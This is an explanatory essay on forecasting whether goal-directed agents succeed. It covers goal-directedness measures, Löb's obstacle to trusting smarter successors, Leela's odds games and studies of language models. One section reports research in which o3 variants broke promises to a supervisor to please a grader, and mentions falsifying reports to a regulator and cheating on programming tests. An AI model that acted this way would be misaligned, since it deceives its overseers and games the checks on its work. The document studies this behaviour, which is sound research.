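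To use the repaired model, you need to know the agent's goal, its β, its options, and how likely each option is to be better or worse than it looks. That likelihood determines how much credit you give the agent for knowing more than you. If you thought B was good in only one case in a hundred, your forecast for a perfect chooser would be 0.504, barely better than your own 0.5. Someone who can't imagine the options, like the person with the air conditioner blueprint, can't use the model.

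### A lower bound from your own best plan

Even without a list of options, you may be able to think of one good plan and expect the agent to do at least as well, as Demski's Bob expects of Alice. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent "instrumentally efficient" relative to you if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of in the same domain. If your best plan would succeed 70% of the time, you should give such an agent at least a 70% chance of success. In the example with options A and B, this lower bound is 0.5, and an agent that can tell the cases apart achieves 0.54.

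You can also use the bound to reject other people's predictions. Suppose somebody claims that an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would follow a plan that makes a million, and you can see a way to make two million. That gives you reason to doubt the claim, although the AI may have found a plan better than yours. If it does follow the million-paperclip plan, you have reason to raise your estimate of how many paperclips that plan makes or lower your estimate for your own, as you would revise your view of a chess move after Deep Blue surprised you by playing it.

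The bound rests on several assumptions:

- You have the agent's preferences right. A plan that serves some other goal sets no minimum.
- The agent is able to carry out your plan, with the resources and time that it actually has.
- The agent considers at least as wide a range of strategies as you do, and knows the facts that your plan relies on, such as a change to the lock's code.
- You have not overestimated your plan. This is easy to do if you choose it from a long list. If ten plans each have a 50% chance of success and your estimates have a standard error of 10 percentage points, the best-looking plan will seem to have a chance of about 65%.

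Even when all of these hold, the bound applies to the agent's average result, and any single attempt can turn out worse.

Arbital notes that no known agent is efficient relative to all of humanity outside very limited domains. Corporations, for example, are not. A company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. But a modern chess program is effectively efficient relative to an ordinary player, who will never find a better move than the program's by thinking about the board.

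One commenter objected that few arguments about superintelligence depend on an AI being better than people in every way, and that most of the important effects would appear sooner. The person who replied conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. The commenter was willing to make the weaker assumption that the AI's beliefs are at least as good as an average college graduate's. This suggests a more cautious way to use the bound, based on the best plan that a less able person would think of. This gives a lower but safer minimum.

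### Does the goal-based description earn its place?

All four methods assume that the agent has the goal you think it has. But you can invent a goal to fit anything after the fact. If 30 coin tosses land in a random-looking order, you can say that a mind wanted exactly that order. Yudkowsky's test in *Measuring Optimization Power* is whether stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is shortens your description of future events by more than the length of the statement. If a coin always comes up heads, you can just say so, and there's no point in saying that it wants to.

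Whether an outcome is evidence of an agent depends on how much more probable it is with an agent than without one. As one reader pointed out, if you know that any agent present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an agent, even though it would occur by chance only once in 1,024 times.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They define a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its actions, and an agent by a goal that it pursues. In their experiments, a triangle moves through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis averages over rules that choose the next move from the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it. The agent hypothesis averages over the four goals of reaching a particular balloon, and over different rates of error. Each hypothesis starts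 with a probability of one half, so after watching the triangle, the observer calculates

P(agent | actions) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>),

where M<sub>g</sub> and M<sub>d</sub> are the probabilities of the observed actions under the agent and device hypotheses. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
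|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 that it is an agent. The inefficient route to the blue balloon also points to an agent, because a device would be very unlikely to get there. For the triangle that switches balloons, the result depends on whether the observer assumes an agent can change its goal. Orseau and colleagues assumed it occasionally does and got 30.3. Without that assumption the figure was 92.1, which would have made the device hypothesis more probable.

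MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps predict an agent's actions. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, uses the noisy-rational model. For each level of success an agent might have, they assume the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the agent. They then find the β that best predicts the agent's actual behaviour. The score is the average log probability the model gives the agent's actions, minus the log probability from guessing uniformly at random.

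For example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the best β is ln 2, which gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. The score is zero if the mouse moves at random or can't affect whether it gets the cheese.

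MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without the wind blowing it over a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's behaviour more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real one.

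In both methods, the observer has to work out which actions would best serve each goal. This is easy in a small grid, but it fails when the agent is smarter than the observer. The observer will mistake some of the agent's best moves for errors, and so underestimate how goal-directed it is. You can avoid this problem by testing forecasts of results instead. Suppose a rating gives a player a 90% chance of winning each game, and she wins 18 out of 20, with no draws. Her results are about 1,600 times as probable under the rating as they would be if each game were a coin toss, and you can calculate this without judging her moves.

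### What later work has added

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures only show how well a model fits a system, and can't be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese behaves like one that doesn't. Even when there is cheese, the observer has to decide whether the goal is that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. But fit is what matters for prediction, so a goal that doesn't affect behaviour is correctly scored zero. Their objection about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

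Another problem is that an agent may fail because it lacks ability or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result).

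Researchers gave language models simulated blocks to stack, and first tested skills such as estimating a block's height from unreliable measurements. From these tests they calculated how well each model should do at a larger task, such as building the tallest possible two-block tower. Most of the models, which date from spring 2025 or earlier, did worse than calculated. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. A model's goal-directedness is how much it improves on random performance, as a fraction of the improvement its skills allow. You can use this fraction to make a forecast. If random towers average 15 cm, and a model's measuring skill should get it to 17 cm, the forecast for a model with a goal-directedness of 0.5 is an average of 16 cm.

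An agent's goal can also predict its result better than it predicts its route. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated a grid towards a goal square. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key, but it reached the goal square 98.9% of the time. The goal predicted the result less reliably when there were two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model then succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% with no key.

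Demski's suggestion that Bob can often do without a separate record of Alice's beliefs has some experimental support. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that uses an agent's movements to predict which of 24 places the agent is heading for. The predictions became much worse without the component that represents the agent's desires, but hardly changed without the one for its beliefs. Beliefs were still necessary for predicting what the agent would do if it thought a particular place was closed.

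An agent's beliefs matter even more when it moves to a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's goal and its entire record in one environment may not determine what it will do in another. In the paper's example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its current patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two accounts of how the treatments work fit everything the AI has seen. On one account, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of these new patients and the second for 80%. On the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer can rule out a choice only if some alternative is better on every account that fits the record, so here the observer can't rule out either treatment. If the first account is true and the AI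 believes the second, it will pick the treatment that works 20% of the time while trying to do the best for its patients.

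## Can an agent prove that a smarter successor will do well?

An agent that is about to build a smarter agent, or to rewrite its own program, has the new agent's design but no record of its results. Vingean reflection is the attempt to justify trust in a smarter agent based on how it chooses, without knowing what it will choose. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares set out the problem in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. As MIRI's *New report* explains, Vinge's Principle means that a self-improving agent can reason about its successors only in abstract terms.

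Deep Blue's programmers were in this position when they decided to run it against Kasparov. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, knowing how it searched gave them a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and was good at it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of visiting a new city. You might plan your driving route in advance but not each step you'll walk, because you trust your future self to work those out. Even deciding to think about a chess move for another minute involves some of this trust. You can't know in advance what you'll think, but you wouldn't bother if you expected to be trying to lose.

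The standard theory of rational choice is little help here because it assumes logical omniscience. An agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs, and knows that its successor will choose rationally, already knows what the successor will choose. The 2015 report therefore reviews work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. Real agents are unlikely to rely on proof for everything, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, think proof is a good place to start because engineers already use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. They also point out that the new problem is much harder, since existing methods might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement but not that an AI general will run a war well.

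### A parent, a successor and a water tank

Suppose a parent program is about to hand control of a water tank to a successor, and the goal is to keep the tank from overflowing tomorrow. Both programs have the same equations for the inflow, but only the successor is fast enough to work out what they imply, so the parent can't predict which valve setting the successor will choose. The successor uses a setting only if it finds a proof, in some formal theory T, that the tank won't overflow at that setting. If it finds no proof, it opens the drain fully, which the parent has already proved safe.

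This is a simple case of the "suggester-verifier" design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014). A clever but untrusted component suggests an action, along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the check fails.

Write S(a) for "the tank will not overflow at setting a", and □S(a) for "T proves S(a)". By inspecting the successor's program, the parent can prove that

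for every a, if the successor chooses a, then □S(a) or a is the default.

The proof here covers every choice the successor might make, so the parent has proved something about the successor's choice without learning what it will be. Arbital gives this as the rule in the study of tiling agents, which are agents that build successors much like themselves, as one tile repeats the next.

To conclude that the tank won't overflow, the parent also needs

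for every a, if □S(a), then S(a).

In other words, whatever T proves about the settings is true. Anyone who trusts T would accept this, but the parent also reasons in T, and T can't prove it.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. So T can justify the step from "provable" to "true" for a given statement only if it already proves that statement. In the example, T could justify the step for every setting only if it proved every setting safe, including the one that shuts the drain and floods the building. The parent can still take the step for a particular setting, but only if T proves that setting safe, and the successor was supposed to find that proof.

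Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then φ".

1. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L. Putting these together, it proves φ.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
3. By assumption, T also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". So it proves "if L is provable, then φ", which is L.
4. T has now proved L, so by step 1 it proves φ.

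Most of this applies to belief as well as to formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to three conditions: an agent believes whatever it can prove, believes what follows from its beliefs, and believes that it has those beliefs. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief meet all three conditions and become inconsistent once they contain self-referring sentences. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

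### Why not simply assume that the proofs are true?

Fallenstein and Soares show that adding the missing step to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent. When φ is "0 = 1", the axiom implies that T never proves a contradiction, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the successor could find a "proof" that any setting was safe.

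Fallenstein and Soares also give a non-technical example of how such an agent could go wrong, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants somebody to press a button, and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or leave everything as it is. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

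An agent that uses ordinary set theory without the extra axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle is therefore useful, because removing it carelessly would bring the paradox back.

*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the obstacle disappears if agents can hold beliefs outside their logic. Any agent that acts on its proofs must already believe that they are true, even though it can't prove this. That is a fair description of how people use mathematics, but a parent that approves its successor because of such a belief is no longer acting on proofs in T alone. The original difficulty returns if the successor is to approve its own successors in the same way, because the parent then has to trust decisions that rest on the outside belief as well.

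The parent's difficulty is partly one of timing. The parent could check a proof line by line once the successor had found it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) stresses that delegation requires much more, because the parent has to affirm every judgement the successor might make before the successor has made any of them.

### Ways round the obstacle

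The tank problem has an easy fix, which is for the parent to use a stronger theory, consisting of T and the axiom that whatever T proves is true. The parent can then take the missing step, because the axiom is about the successor's theory and not its own. The successor can't do the same for a successor of its own unless that one uses a theory weaker than T. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of such theories, starting with T<sub>0</sub>, ordinary set theory, in which each T<sub>n+1</sub> adds the axiom that whatever T<sub>n</sub> proves is true. Each new version of an agent may be faster than the last, but it has to reason in a weaker theory, so an agent that starts at T<sub>7</sub> can rewrite itself only seven times.

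Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented the step from "provable" to "true" in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They had to assume that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory can't prove there is one. This assumption again makes the theory they reason in stronger than the theory whose proofs they trust.

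Fallenstein and Soares report a more promising result: an infinite sequence of theories, each able to prove that the next is right about a limited class of statements. An agent can move along this sequence forever. The statements must have the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds up to t", where a computer could check each case. "The tank never overflows" qualifies, but "somebody eventually presses the button" doesn't, because no amount of waiting could show it to be false. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up rewards over time, as long as later rewards count for less and the agent can compute the quantities involved.

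*Working through a small tiling result* considers a program that is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. Its designer wants every program in the chain to keep taking the chocolate. If the program accepts only successors that it can prove will have this effect, Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting even an exact copy of itself. The post instead calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. The program can easily prove that its copy is good, because the copy takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only after finding a proof that the successor is good.

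However, this shows only that the proofs will exist. To conclude that later programs will take the chocolate, you still have to trust the proofs, which you can only do from outside the system. The method is also brittle, because the program rejects a harmless successor that would accept a proof that a proof exists in place of the proof itself.

A machine could also leave its proof checker alone and rewrite only the rest of its code. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can prove things about the system even as it changes. But people then have to trust the checker from the start, and the machine can't improve it.

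### Probability instead of proof

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one early system that used probabilities to get around the theorem still fell into the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form.

The best-developed approach is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or disproved, and revises them as it computes. By definition, no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. This gives the inductor a form of self-trust. A reply under *Working through a small tiling result* explains that if you tell a logical inductor that its future self will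 assign probability p to a statement, its own probability for that statement tends towards p in the long run.

In the tank example, suppose the parent gives each of two settings a 50% chance of being safe. It expects further computation to raise one to 90% and lower the other to 10%, but has no idea which. If it trusts its future probabilities, it can already be 90% confident that the tank won't overflow, because it will use whichever setting reaches 90%. The proof-based parent couldn't rely on future conclusions in this way, because it couldn't infer that a statement was true from the fact that its successor had proved it.

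The guarantee holds only in the long run, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. No practical computer could run the method. The result is also about a later stage of the same reasoning process, so a parent can't use it to decide whether to trust a successor with a different design.

An agent can trust its future beliefs without trusting its future choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs about choices for agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit itself to before learning what situation it is in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start, covering every situation. If its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it is built, it never has a reason to prefer modifying itself. But because it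 has chosen all its actions in advance, it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

Another version of the agent makes each choice separately, without knowing how it will choose elsewhere. It can settle on a worse option when its choices have to match. Suppose you offer it $10 for pressing a green button twice or $5 for pressing a red one twice, and erase its memory of the first press. If it thinks its other press will probably be red, it will press red too. Demski and colleagues make assumptions that exclude such cases, then show that this agent also never prefers to modify itself. The agent knows that each later choice will be the option its decision rule ranks highest, but not which option that is.

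This is much closer to Vingean reflection, but the proof needs another strong assumption. For example, if the highest value the agent would calculate for any single option is 0.7, it must already expect at least 0.7 from its later choice. A reasoner with limited computing power might be unable to know that figure until it had done the calculation. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also allow each self-modification to change the agent's response to only one situation. They conjecture that logical induction with some extra conditions would support a more realistic theorem, but nobody has proved one yet.

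### Trusting a design or a record

You need only a probability to forecast that a stronger agent will succeed, and evidence well short of proof can provide one. Deep Blue's programmers had evidence from its design, and a chess rating is evidence from a player's past games.

Developers who let AI systems propose changes to their own code often rely on a record of this kind, using automated tests to decide which changes to keep. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automated test that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. They construct an update that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. The result also holds for tests that use randomness, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

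The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious test. A program that accepts only updates with a valid proof of improvement can avoid every bad one, provided its theory proves only true statements, but it will also reject some good ones. The theorem also doesn't show how often a test would fail on ordinary updates, which aren't designed to defeat it.

Moser and colleagues also show that a program can reliably find improvements if it has a finite list of proposals and runs each for a limited time. But "improvement" here means a higher score within that time. They construct a chain of updates in which this score rises at every step while the agent's true performance falls. For example, each new version might do slightly better in a one-hour test and slightly worse afterward. An observer who saw only the test results would become more confident with every update, and would need evidence from longer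 runs or from the design itself to discover the decline.

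## When do forecasts from goals come true, and when do they fail?

In a board game, the players' goal is known. If you forecast that the better player will win and you are wrong, then, bad luck aside, you misjudged either how strong the players were or whether the better player could win from that position. Outside games, you may also have misjudged the goal.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000, and professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. According to Google DeepMind (2026), about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

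The 1 in 10,000 figure estimates the chance that a person would play the move, so it shows how poor a guide human play was to AlphaGo's. AlphaGo had learned first from thousands of expert games, then from thousands of games against itself. Google DeepMind says the program had one neural network to select moves and another to predict the winner, so its designers had also treated the move and the result as separate problems. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move and decided it was creative.

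The commentators reasonably suspected a blunder, because DeepMind had revealed AlphaGo only that January, giving them little time to judge its strength. The program won the match 4–1, which surprised everyone, including its makers. They had all known its goal, but nobody had a good enough estimate of its strength.

### Starting without a piece

A player far stronger than its opponent can also lose if it starts far enough behind. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, run versions that give odds, meaning Leela starts the game with a piece missing. Its goal is the same in every game, so the results give an idea of how large a head start cancels its advantage in skill.

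| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes | 3–7 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 minutes | 8.5–0.5 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
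| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 minutes | 22–9 |
| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes | 14–20 |

(All the players also got a few extra seconds for each move, or up to 30 seconds in the slow games.)

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Navara won easily and Liang lost. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the difference to a new neural network, which the developers had trained specially for playing a piece down. Playing well from a bad position is evidently a separate skill, and you could not have judged how good Leela was at it from its record in even games.

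Joel Benjamin was IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov. According to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), he won two games, lost one and drew five against Leela at knight odds, with Leela spending only about a second on each move. A day after the match ended, Caruana, then second in the world rankings, played three-minute games with the same handicap and managed one draw in nine. Benjamin is a much weaker player than Caruana, but he had an hour on his clock.

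The effect of the clock is just as large at rook odds. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost his match even though he had expected the larger handicap to help him more. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares fast and slow games. In three-minute games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela performed like a player rated 2909. In the slow games in Jerusalem, it performed like one rated 2321. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2600 should score about 14% against it in fast games and 83% in slow ones. The developers estimate that a slow game at rook odds is fair for a player rated about 2400, which would lower the 83% to 76%.

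Even with an hour and a half, the players in Jerusalem had to be very accurate to win. A stronger chess program checked their moves, and all five winners scored at least 97% for accuracy, while some of the losers scored 90% to 92%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something.

For the queen-for-knight games, the developers offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed and only Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, succeeded. He had a losing record on his first day, and he partly credited his later success to practice in even faster games against Leela playing without a queen. So a forecast based on Leela's skill also has to account for how much its opponent has learned about beating it.

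Someone who knows Leela's goal and strength can also expect too many wins if they don't know how strong an opponent it plays for. Leela's developers found that it plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50% at the odds given. If the opening goes badly, it often repeats moves and accepts a draw, even against a weak player it would probably have beaten. In Jerusalem it performed at 2417 against titled players but at only 2321 overall.

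### Do language models fail in pursuit of a goal?

The rules of chess define a win, but it is less clear what goals language models end up with when developers try to give them goals through training and instructions. When a model does something nobody wanted, it may be consistently pursuing some other goal, and someone who knew that goal could have predicted the failure. The model may also be erratic, in which case nobody could have predicted the failure from a goal.

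Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each there is. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times, with different random seeds, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence". A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose error comes entirely from variance scores 1.

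Hägele and colleagues tested several 2025 models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) on exam questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. The same pattern appeared when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate. So the pattern probably isn't explained by harder questions taking longer alone.

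Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of small models, while on the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, apparently because they learned where the lowest point was faster than they learned to move towards it steadily.

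Someone who knew the user's request and roughly how capable the models were could have predicted their successes, but not most of their failures on long tasks. Assuming a hidden goal would not have helped predict those failures either, because a model with a hidden goal should go wrong in the same direction each time.

However, this measure can make a consistent fault look like noise. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Under squared error, bias² is 2(1 − p)² and variance is 2p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. A model that sabotaged one answer in ten, always in the same way, would have an error-incoherence of 0.9. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different formula for the error, but report that squared error gave similar results.

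The tasks were also unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing for these tasks, and they expect bias to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. For open-ended safety questions, which have no correct answer, they could measure only how much the answers varied. But an agent can vary its answers a great deal while pursuing a single result, just as a chess program can vary its moves while trying to win.

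Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. So a system's goal should be a better guide to its results when it can check its work and try again than when it has only one attempt, as is the case for many actions in the real world.

### Do they use the abilities they have?

A model may consistently pursue the goal its user set without fully applying its abilities to it. Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness score measures how fully a model applies them. They tested eight models on four tasks with up to five simulated blocks. The first task was to build the tallest possible two-block tower. The second was to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The third was to build those two towers while some actions failed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages appeared. The fourth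 was the same as the third, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

No model fully used its abilities on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Each measurement had a standard error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is therefore typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by 0.2 cm. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't take any. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm.

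You could have predicted from the goal alone that the towers would be better than random ones, but not how much better. The models' records would have helped with that, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so a model that underperformed on one was likely to underperform on the others. Arghal and colleagues found something similar with the language model they tested on grids. It did worse as the grids became harder, but its performance held steady when they changed a grid without changing its difficulty.

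Everitt and colleagues also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level that its skills allowed, possibly because the model had other goals as well. Developers may train models to keep their answers short and to finish promptly, and measuring a block 16 times conflicts with both. If so, the predictor was wrong because they left out some of the model's goals.

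### When two goals fit the same record

An agent's goal is harder to identify if two candidate goals have called for the same behaviour in everything you have seen. In much of a language model's training, an automatic grader scores its answers, usually rewarding what the developers want. When it does, a model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intend. To tell these aims apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

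One experiment trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behavior to imitate. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might infer that everyone shared them, and follow them in order to be helpful.

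Højmark and colleagues did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that included no safety training. They then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using that tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

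Suppose you had forecast each run from a goal alone. If you count the two beliefs equally, you would have been right this often:

| Forecast | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its promise, as the supervisor would want | 68% | 52% |
| It does what it believes the grader rewards | 58% | 89% |

Neither goal predicts the early version's behavior very well. The goal of pleasing the grader predicts most of what the late version does, but you can use it to make predictions only if you know what the model believes about the grader. Predictions that assumed the late version wanted to keep its word would have been little better than a coin toss.

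A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, adds a check on two models that another group had trained until they cheated on programming tests. The documents in this check described the grader's supposed preference on a harmless matter of programming style. Reversing that preference changed gpt-oss-120b's use of the style by an average of 33 percentage points before the training in cheating and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 2 points before the training and 15 after.

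The o3 results come from a single training run and from short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed more than beliefs about the grader. Both copies of the early version broke their promises much less often than the model did before it was given any documents, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. But this would affect both copies equally, so it can't explain why the gap between them was much wider in the late version.

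### What a forecast of success needs

These cases suggest four conditions for forecasting that an agent will succeed. The forecaster must know the agent's goal, and that goal must stay the same over the forecast period. The outcome must be physically possible. The agent must have the resources to bring it about, and it must face no equally capable opponent.

Doubt about the goal puts a ceiling on the forecast. Suppose you are 80% sure that you know what an agent wants. If you are right, it will succeed 95% of the time, and if you are wrong, the outcome will happen anyway 5% of the time. Your forecast is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. If you then learned that the agent never fails, the forecast would rise only to 0.81. You would gain more by finding out about the goal. (Mistakes about the goal matter even more in estimates of risk, where a capable agent with the wrong goal may do great harm.)

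The agent's goal also has more time to change in a long forecast. If the agent has a 1% chance each day of dropping its goal for another, it has only a 37% chance of still having the original goal after 100 days.

A predictor has to weigh an agent's resources and its opposition together. Leela's position without a rook would be lost against perfect play, but it won most of its games in Jerusalem because its opponents made mistakes. It could not expect to do that against an equally strong program. Even from a level start, two equally strong programs each have an expected score of only 0.5, though either would be a good bet against a person. If several agents have incompatible goals, their probabilities of success can't add up to more than 1, so a predictor who gives each of them a 90% chance because each is brilliant is contradicting himself.

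### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so an outcome can be possible and still be out of an agent's reach. A textbook example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If x is exactly 0.75, it never changes, but a small error d becomes about −2d after one step, so the error roughly doubles at every step while it remains small.

Suppose an agent wants x to be close to 0.75 after 50 steps, but can set x only once, at the start, to within one millionth. If the error doubles at each step, the agent will have lost all control after about 20 steps, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. With instruments a thousand times as precise, it would keep control for only 10 more steps. To control x for 50 steps, it would have to set x to better than one part in 10<sup>15</sup>. When success depends on a single action so far in advance,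 learning that the agent is extremely intelligent should barely raise a forecast that it will succeed.

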